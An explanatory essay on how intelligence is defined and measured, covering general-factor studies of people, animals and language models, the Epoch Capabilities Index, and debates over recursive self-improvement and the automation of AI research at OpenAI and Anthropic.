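The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo starts from what scientists need the word for. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, sets five requirements for a useful notion of intelligence:

- It doesn't favour any species.
- It doesn't favour living things over artificial ones, or the reverse.
- It allows different mechanisms to produce intelligence.
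- It adds something that related notions, such as cognition and rationality, don't already provide.
- It stays reasonably close to how scientists use the word.

Coelho Mollo then proposes that a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. Behaviour is general if it is appropriate in many different circumstances, flexible if it changes appropriately when circumstances do, and adaptive if it changes appropriately based on the system's past.

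The last of these gives the clearest reason to exclude an electron. Nothing about an electron in its lowest state depends on how it got there, so one that has made the drop a million times behaves exactly like one that has made it once. A simple thermostat and Stockfish don't learn from experience either. Stockfish will lose the same game in the same way until its developers change it. A bacterium has a memory of a few seconds, which it uses to tell whether the concentration of food is rising as it swims.

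Coelho Mollo considers a more liberal view, on which nearly all living and artificial systems have at least a little intelligence. This view has trouble meeting the fourth requirement. Scientists can already say that bacteria have cognition, in a broad sense that covers many kinds of information processing or self-maintenance, and adding that they are slightly intelligent tells us little more. Bacteria could still turn out to be intelligent, but only if experiments show that they meet the higher standard. The argument applies even more strongly to electrons, since physicists learn nothing new by calling an electron's lowest energy state a success.

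Coelho Mollo also thinks that Deep Blue and AlphaGo are rational within their games but not intelligent, because they lack generality. This would also exclude Stockfish, so a definition that doesn't favor organisms over machines can still exclude a machine that plays chess better than any living person.

The tests classify the six systems differently. Except for those described above, the entries in the table are applications of the tests, not findings by the researchers who proposed them.

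| System | Does a goal describe it better than a mechanism? | Does it find new means when blocked? | Does it learn from its past? | Does it have unlimited outputs from a fixed description? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | About equally well | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Probably | Sometimes | Over a few seconds | Unclear |
| Stockfish | Yes | Yes, within chess | No | Yes, for chess |
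| Stock market | Unclear, since traders want different things | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four tests can exclude the electron and include the person. They give different results for nearly everything in between, including most of the systems that people use broad definitions to discuss.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Several of these tests require someone to choose what to measure. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this choice is unavoidable. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. On their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system has each of these properties depends on a prior choice, and they call the set of choices a *reference frame*.

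Whether an electron seems to have a preference can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. If we draw it around the atom, the energy inside falls as the atom gives off light, as though something there preferred less energy. If we include the light, the total energy never changes and the apparent preference disappears. Niels Bohr gave a more familiar example of a person with a stick. We can count the stick as part of the person or as part of their surroundings, just as we could count the scalpel as part of the surgeon.

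Which goal a system has depends on our choice, because some goal fits any behaviour. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, which we could say is its goal. A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A goal that values every outcome equally is consistent with anything a system does. Whether a system adapts similarly depends on which changes we decide to count. A working thermostat changes its behaviour by turning the heating on when the room cools, but it follows the same rule throughout.

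*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar position. It defines agency relative to stated choices, such as what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, and compares systems only when those choices match.

None of this means that every answer is equally good. In physics, speed also depends on a frame of reference. Someone asleep on a train is motionless relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. This isn't a problem for physicists because they have exact rules for converting one answer into the other. Abel and colleagues don't yet define their frames precisely, and they say it is unclear how to choose between them. Until someone does better, two people who disagree about an electron can only state which frames they chose and explain what those frames are useful for.

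Others look for a difference in the systems themselves. *A Matter of Time* (2026) defines goal-directedness as behaviour biased towards keeping a system viable, and autonomy as a system's capacity to rebuild the structures it depends on. A bacterium constantly replaces its own parts, which an electron can't do because it has none. But Stockfish doesn't maintain itself either, so a definition of intelligence based on this idea would also exclude some of the machines people most want to discuss.

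Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, warn that people use "goal-directed" equivocally, for both physical processes and human agents. The philosopher Ernest Nagel accepted the wide use, on which any process that restores an equilibrium has a goal. Beni and Friston keep the wide use but separate systems that merely follow a path set by physics from systems that model the consequences of their actions. For the second kind, a goal is a future state that they intend, whether or not it comes about, as when a person plans a holiday and then misses the flight. An electron has no representation of its lowest energy state before reaching it. The second kind therefore excludes the electron and the thermostat but includes Stockfish, which examines millions of positions that never occur on the board.

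### Mass, energy and intelligence

A concept that covers both electrons and people can still be useful if the same laws hold for everything it covers, as they do for mass and energy. Including the electron is therefore not necessarily a flaw in a definition, though it has counted as one so far.

A person who weighs 70 kilograms and climbs a flight of stairs 3 metres high gains about 2,000 joules of energy. An electron that drops from the second level of a hydrogen atom to the first gives up about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The climb therefore takes as much energy as about 10²¹ of these drops release. The comparison is physically meaningful because energy is conserved. A perfect machine that collected the light from that many atoms could lift the person up the stairs.

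Optimization power has a common unit, the bit, but no such law. A gram of hydrogen contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms. If each atom had 1,024 states and its electron settled into the lowest, each would score 10 bits and the gram would score 6 × 10²⁴. An engineer who picks the best of a billion designs scores about 30 bits. Nobody can convert the hydrogen's bits into a better engine, and the total doesn't help us predict what the gas will do.

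One physical law does apply to both electrons and computers. When an electron that was equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states settles into one, its entropy falls by 10 bits, and the entropy of its surroundings must rise by at least as much. The same is true when a computer clears 10 bits of memory. At room temperature, each must give off at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat. But the law only sets a minimum increase in the entropy of the surroundings. It doesn't imply that anything that meets this minimum can reason, or that its abilities will grow.

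Beni and Friston's account rests on another candidate, the *free energy principle*. Roughly, it describes self-organising systems as if they were minimising an upper bound on how surprising their observations are. Since the principle covers the weather and evolution as well as people, falling under it can't explain why "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot", so Beni and Friston need a further distinction.

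Choi compares intelligence density with temperature, which every physical system also has to some degree. Temperature is useful in physics because it predicts that heat will flow from a hotter object to a colder one when they touch. Intelligence density doesn't predict what a logic gate with a density of 0.25 and a brain with a much lower one will do when we put them side by side. A useful law of intelligence might be that a system which hits small targets in one field will tend to hit them in others. The electron doesn't fit this law, because it hits a target of one in 1,024 every time but can't hit any other.

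## Whether intelligence is one quantity

A system that does well in one field is likely to do well in others only if abilities tend to go together. If they do, it makes sense to place people and machines on one scale and call a machine far above us. Otherwise, it isn't clear what "far above the human level" means. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that forecasts of exponential growth also need a single scale.

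### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" was the reason. Some invented scores show how the statistics work:

| Pupil | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Chen | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
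| Dina | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Eli | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no tendency to rise or fall together. Each pair of tests here has a correlation of 0.5. Dina and Eli do fairly well on everything, but Ben beats Dina at arithmetic.

Because the tests correlate, one number per pupil can summarize much of the table. The totals explain two-thirds of the variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ. The best single number would have explained only a third if the tests had been unrelated, and all of it if every test had put the pupils in the same order. This single dimension is called the *general factor*. Methods of calculating it vary a little, and factor analysis in the strict sense first removes whatever is peculiar to each test, which would lower the figure here from two-thirds to a half.

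In people, ability tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a general factor explains 40 to 50% of the variance in scores (Ilić and Gignac, 2024, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). This factor doesn't depend much on the choice of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a study in which the general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95. The general factor also helps predict performance at school and work, and health. We can therefore learn a good deal about a person's mind from one number, though it leaves at least half of the variation in test scores unexplained.

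### Mice, dogs and bees

Other animals show a similar pattern. Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including navigation and fear conditioning, that made different demands on their senses and movements. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor explained 38% of the variance. Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams (2016) tested 68 border collies on getting round barriers, following a person's pointing and telling larger quantities from smaller ones. A general factor explained only 17% of the variance. *Canine intelligence* (Dolan, 2024) describes a later study at Eötvös Loránd University that also found a general factor in dogs. Honeybees' scores on three learning tasks also correlate positively.

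But these studies compare mice with mice and dogs with dogs. They show that some dogs are better than others at a range of tasks, not that dogs are more intelligent than mice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that abilities correlate only weakly across species, because evolution has fitted each species to its own way of life. The online post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* jokes that a bat scientist would find that humans have "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

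### The general factor in AI

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI by analysing models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, as they would analyse pupils' exam scores. Ilić and Gignac did this with 591 language models and 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor explained 66% of the variance in scores, well above the figure for humans.

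Ilić and Gignac suggest two reasons for the difference. Models don't get tired, so they can take very long tests, which have less random error. The tests were also more alike than the ones psychologists give people, and none measured spatial ability. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only how much each model has learned.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes disagreement over the number of factors partly to the choice of tests. The newest studies, including Krakauer's and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), mostly find one dominant factor.

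| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor explains 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | General factor explains 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component explains 90% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the largest factor explains almost 70% of the variance, and that two smaller factors are too large to attribute to chance.

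Some of this agreement between tests comes from progress over time. The research group Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations, so Krakauer also grouped the models by release date. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards, when developers began to build models specialised in reasoning. Krakauer warns that the last group is too small to confirm a change. With random scores for four models on four tests, the first component would typically explain about 60% of the variance.

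### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. Even for benchmarks in different categories, it was 0.68. This is Epoch AI's reason for merging benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A plain average wouldn't work, because most models have taken only some of the tests, and one that had taken only easy ones would come out too high. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* allows for this:

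expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is its slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and s together from all the known scores.

The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The formula doesn't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

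| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last figure, a record, comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the record would have risen from about 137 in September 2024 to about 167 by November 2026, which is about 7 points below Fable 5.2's score.

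Epoch AI also calculates the index for single subjects, where models can rank differently than they do overall. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee, reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### What a point is worth

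Epoch AI's index ranks models plausibly, but the distances between them are harder to interpret. IQ has the same problem. Psychologists chose 100 as the average, so a person with an IQ of 150 isn't 50% more intelligent than average. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances on the index come largely from its formula, and that other formulas would fit the scores about as well. The effect of a point also depends on the benchmark. Ten more points multiply a model's odds of success by about eight on ARC-AGI and by just over two on WeirdML.

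Two measures can both show that a model has improved but give very different pictures of how much. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points more than Opus 4.5 on the index, which is about four months' progress at the usual rate. On METR's measure, the length of task that the model completes half the time rose from 293 minutes to 719. If minutes were units of capability, this gain of 426 minutes would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined.

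Benchmarks also change as models do, because designers want tests that separate the best current systems. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about one and a half times as steep as older ones, according to the post. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The new tests may therefore partly explain the faster rise since 2024, though the post describes the evidence for this as far from conclusive.

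Extending the scale upwards is harder still. For ARC-AGI, the formula predicts a score of 99.8% for a model at 174 on the scale and 99.97% for one at 184. A few badly worded questions could hide so small a difference. Epoch AI gives a model an index score only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a machine that got nearly everything right would have no score until someone wrote harder tests. Nobody knows whether the abilities those tests required would still be correlated.

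### A summary or a cause

A general factor can summarise test scores very well without being something inside each mind that could be increased. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical factor from a psychological one, a single capacity that causes people to do well or badly on tests of all kinds. Finding the statistical factor doesn't prove that the psychological one exists, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916.

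Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5, much as they do in people. A statistician would find a general factor even though there is no general ability. Improving one of the 100 abilities would help a little on about half the tests, and nothing would improve them all at once. In other theories, abilities help one another develop, as reading helps a child learn history. On either account, the general factor is a useful total with many causes, like GDP in Vinding's comparison.

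Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the same uncertainty about AI, with two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on every benchmark, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything.

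The first component explained about half the variance in Epoch AI's data, and the second mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude was relatively good at acting as an agent, such as by operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's focus on coding agents hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics, which is slight evidence for the contingent world. The weakness in mathematics didn't last. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of a very difficult mathematics benchmark, where Opus 4.5 had scored below 10%. Either a general improvement or extra work on mathematics could explain the higher score.

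AI developers come closer than psychologists to being able to adjust intelligence directly, since they can make a model larger and see what happens. Among the models Ilić and Gignac studied, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. Model size therefore left about 70% of the variation in the general factor unexplained, and gains with size were steepest among the smallest models.

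The difference between the two worlds matters for an intelligence explosion. In a deep world, a machine that got better at designing machines would get better at everything else too. In a contingent world, scores could keep rising as long as developers could pay for the training data and computing power, but a self-improving machine, like its developers, would have to work on each ability separately.

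### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they think there are too many kinds of goal and environment to weigh against one another without arbitrary choices. One method might give a machine an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally reasonable method might give it a very different score. Giving most weight to what people are good at would be unfair to other minds. Humans can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and their plans would fail almost anywhere in the universe other than the Earth's surface.

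They instead describe intelligence as a profile with many dimensions. A system is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goal in more kinds of environment, and there is no particular point at which it becomes a general intelligence. They call minds that work like ours "familiar intelligence". AI, which they call "strange intelligence", can be superhuman at one thing and then make a mistake that no person would, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They think such a mistake is weak evidence about the system's other abilities, just as optical illusions don't show that people are stupid. A high score on an IQ test is equally weak evidence about a machine's other abilities. They expect AI to stay uneven, and think this is much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything.

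People and AI models have different strengths. Most people find ARC-AGI's original puzzles easy but do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. Epoch AI's formula can't describe this by giving people and models one capability number each, because it predicts that whichever has the higher number will score higher on both tests.

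Current models perform unevenly even across fairly similar kinds of work. METR's time horizons, for instance, are much longer for software than for tasks that involve looking at a screen. Fable 5 has done well in mathematics but completed only 16.1% of the online freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which range from data analysis to architecture (Import AI, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came top in a test of 11 kinds of professional work, including law and chip design, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judged it bad at software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. OpenAI's agents also do much better at some research tasks than at others.

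These examples support the claim that AI is strange, but they don't show that it will stay behind people at anything in particular. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in nine months, from 2.5% in October 2025. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that a single scale loses a lot of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". The correlations among AI benchmarks are strong, so a single number loses less than their argument suggests, at least for the kinds of task that benchmarks cover.

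### Davis and the chimpanzees

Ernest Davis, one of the critics of causal entropic forces, had made a related objection in *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's book, the growth rate of intelligence equals the effort that goes into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. Davis objects that this equation treats intelligence as a single number that can grow without limit. He thinks this is more than a simplification, because without it there is much less reason to expect a quick rise from human to superhuman intelligence. Processing speed and memory are quantities, but we don't know how they relate to intelligence. A machine that runs ten times as fast can do the same things in a tenth of the time, but that doesn't necessarily make it more intelligent.

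Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of criticism in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They agree that intelligence isn't a scalar (a single number), that more hardware won't always produce a smarter AI, and that a smarter AI won't always be more powerful. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a single number either, and humans still far surpass chimpanzees. Humans also reached the moon despite their limited minds. An artificial superintelligence could likewise have limits and still be as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees.

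Something could be far more intelligent than people even if intelligence is not one quantity. We can conclude that people are far ahead of chimpanzees without deciding how much weight to give chimpanzees' short-term memory. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence similarly requires a large lead in virtually all domains, without combining them into a single score.

The reply tells us much less about how a machine would get that far ahead. Nearly all people have much of what separates us from chimpanzees, such as language, so it contributes little to the general factor in people, which reflects only how they differ from one another. We can't assume that a machine would get similarly far ahead just by scoring higher on whatever dimension best separates today's models. About 400,000 people also worked on the Apollo programme that led to the moon landing, and they relied on centuries of mathematics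 and engineering, which fits Hanson's view that culture gave humans their lead.

The comparison also does not answer Davis's objection about speed. The human and chimpanzee lines separated at least six million years ago, and for nearly all of that time neither could have built a rocket. We would need evidence about machines to estimate how quickly one could get as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.

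## Whether the argument works without the word "intelligence"

People didn't have to agree on what intelligence is before finding out that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the same applies to machines, and so that the case for superintelligence doesn't need a definition. The philosopher David Chalmers goes further and restates the argument without mentioning intelligence.

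### The forest fire

In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the last thirty years, while chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains accounts for this, and "intelligence" is their label for it, much as doctors may name a disease before they know its cause. They compare intelligence to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they know any chemistry. People also lit fires long before anyone understood combustion, so engineers may be able to build intelligent machines without defining intelligence.

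This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a vague word makes the danger unreal. If machines covered the Earth with their own factories, people would be no safer if philosophers disagreed about what to call it. But someone in a burning forest can already see the fire, while the dispute about superintelligence is over how far something will spread. A forest ranger can predict how far a fire will spread without knowing chemistry, but needs to know how dry the ground is, where the wind is blowing and how earlier fires behaved. The label "intelligence" doesn't give us equivalent information about machines.

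### Chalmers's version

Chalmers first sets out the argument in terms of intelligence. He calls a machine more intelligent than any human "AI+", and one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse "AI++". He admits this assumes intelligence is a single thing that we can measure and compare between systems. For readers who doubt that, he offers a second version that needs only *cognitive capacities*, specific abilities that we can compare between systems.

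Let G be one such capacity, and let H be another that we care about. The argument then has three premises:

1. People can create systems that have more G than people do.
2. If one system has more G than another, its ability to create systems with G is greater in at least the same proportion.
3. A high enough level of G brings any given level of H with it.

It follows that G will rise far above the human level, and H with it, unless something prevents systems from using their abilities. The second premise is a version of Chalmers's *proportionality thesis*.

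Suppose people have 100 units of G and can build a machine with 110. The machine has 1.1 times as much G as its makers, so it can build a machine with at least 1.1 times as much G as their best, or at least 121 units. That machine can build one with at least 133. If each machine does the same, the 49th will have more than 100 times as much G as people have.

Chalmers suggests that G might be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning. The argument doesn't need a definition of intelligence that covers rats, markets and electrons. An electron can't build anything, so the first two premises don't apply to it, and the argument doesn't depend on whether it is slightly intelligent.

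The third premise also requires less than it seems to. A system with a great deal of G doesn't need much H itself, as long as it can create other systems that have it. Chalmers gives the example of happiness. Skill at design probably doesn't make a designer happy, but it might let the designer create happy beings.

Chalmers lists several things that could prevent an explosion even if all three premises were true, including war, an energy shortage and a decision not to build the next machine. He considers lack of motivation the most likely. A company might have doubts about its own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), for example, argues for automating AI research but adds that the company shouldn't necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement.

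### Proportionality

Much depends on the second premise. Chalmers considers what happens if a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The series of machines never ends, but no machine gets more than about 21% above the starting point.

He still finds proportionality plausible because, even among people, small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while the average person of his time designed nothing important.

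In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this example is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Someone who expects returns to shrink later can accept that they were large then. He also accuses Chalmers of equivocating between intelligence and design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer.

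Chalmers can fix the equivocation by using "design ability" throughout. But the example then has a different problem, because Turing's computers had little or no design ability of their own. It also isn't clear that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

Proportionality also depends on the units. If four machines score 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on some scale, each is ten times better than the last. On a logarithmic scale, they score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each improvement is the same size. Chalmers acknowledges that almost any measure on which his argument succeeds can be rescaled into one on which it fails. He therefore requires a measure that agrees reasonably well with our intuitions, which brings back some of the vagueness he was trying to avoid.

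### AI research as the capacity that grows

One way to reduce the vagueness is to replace G with the ability to do AI research. We can define this as how quickly a system could improve AI with a given amount of computing power and data. The amount has to be fixed, or a company could become a better researcher just by buying more chips. The argument becomes:

1. AI systems are better than people at AI research, or soon will be.
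2. Better AI researchers build systems that are better still at AI research, and the returns don't shrink too fast.
3. Systems that are very good at AI research will also be very good in other fields, or will be able to build systems that are.
4. So AI will far surpass people in those fields, unless something prevents it.

This keeps the structure of Good's argument, but the quantity that grows now has a natural unit, time. If a laboratory makes two years' worth of its usual progress in one year, its research is going twice as fast. Researchers can also test the first premise by giving AI systems research tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

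The phrase "too fast" in the second premise has an exact meaning in a simple case. Suppose each time AI doubles its research ability, research goes twice as fast. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long. If it requires three times as much, it takes 1.5 times as long. Progress can therefore speed up even though every discovery is harder than the one before, as long as each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the last.

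### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. His five objections are about growth, and most apply equally well to AI research ability.

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and would reach infinity at 18 months. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, since fast growth often stops. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the human population would become infinite in 2026. The population grew quickly from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

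This is a strong objection to Bostrom's model but a weaker one to the possibility of superintelligence. A machine could greatly exceed people in nearly every field without being "a thousand times more intelligent", a phrase with no clear meaning. The evidence a claim needs depends on how much growth it predicts.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish near the surface are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. The productivity of research into computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find.

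But chips kept improving throughout that period because companies spent far more on research. Falling productivity slows progress only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to make up for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, argues that AI could supply the extra effort. It estimates that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times. The number of AI researchers could therefore grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. This is a serious reply, but the estimate is of researchers rather than discoveries, and extra researchers may have to wait for the same chips.

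That is Thorstad's third objection, bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go infinitely fast and the remaining tenth can't go any faster, the whole process speeds up only tenfold. In AI research, the slow part might be a long training run or the construction of a power station. But a tenfold speed-up would still be enormous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens in a decade and the first atomic bomb follows the discovery of nuclear fission by only about 200 days. A bottleneck can rule out growth towards infinity but still allow a speed-up of this size.

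Physical limits are another obstacle. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits but doubts that human minds are anywhere near them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before they reached limits on power and other resources. If so, the limits don't rule out superintelligence, though building the power stations would still take time.

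Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear improvements in performance.

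Some of these results depend on the scale used. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A program that gains 400 Elo points every decade improves in equal steps by rating, but its expected score relative to an unchanged opponent's grows tenfold each decade. Still, Thorstad is right to ask supporters for a measure that matters and on which growth is exponential. METR's time horizon is one candidate, since it has been doubling every few months, but it covers only certain kinds of task.

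### Can AI do AI research?

A good deal of evidence now supports the first premise. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which followed in November, reports how often its agents finished tasks without human help. An agent here is an AI system that works through a task by itself, for example by writing and running code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

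| Task | Period | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | August to mid-October | 25% |

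OpenAI grouped the first four rows by its estimate of human effort, and warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If the researchers had learned to hand over only suitable tasks, the success rate would have risen without any change in the agents. Because the last two rows differ so much, an average is also a poor guide to any particular part of the work. If code for running models were the slowest step in a project, an agent that excelled at watching training runs might not save much time.

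OpenAI also asked researchers about the agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent among 101 people would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, so the answers reflect how much researchers value the agents rather than how much faster they work with them. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that came up in the interviews, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

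Judgement matters because experiments take a lot of computing power, and a researcher who chooses them badly can waste much of it. An agent could finish every task it was given and still be bad at deciding what a laboratory should work on for a year.

Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

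### Has AI made AI improve faster?

An AI system could be good at research tasks without speeding up progress, for instance because something else limits the pace. The second premise therefore needs evidence about progress itself. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made the estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence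 interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, hadn't caused the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this. But METR judged that AI couldn't yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

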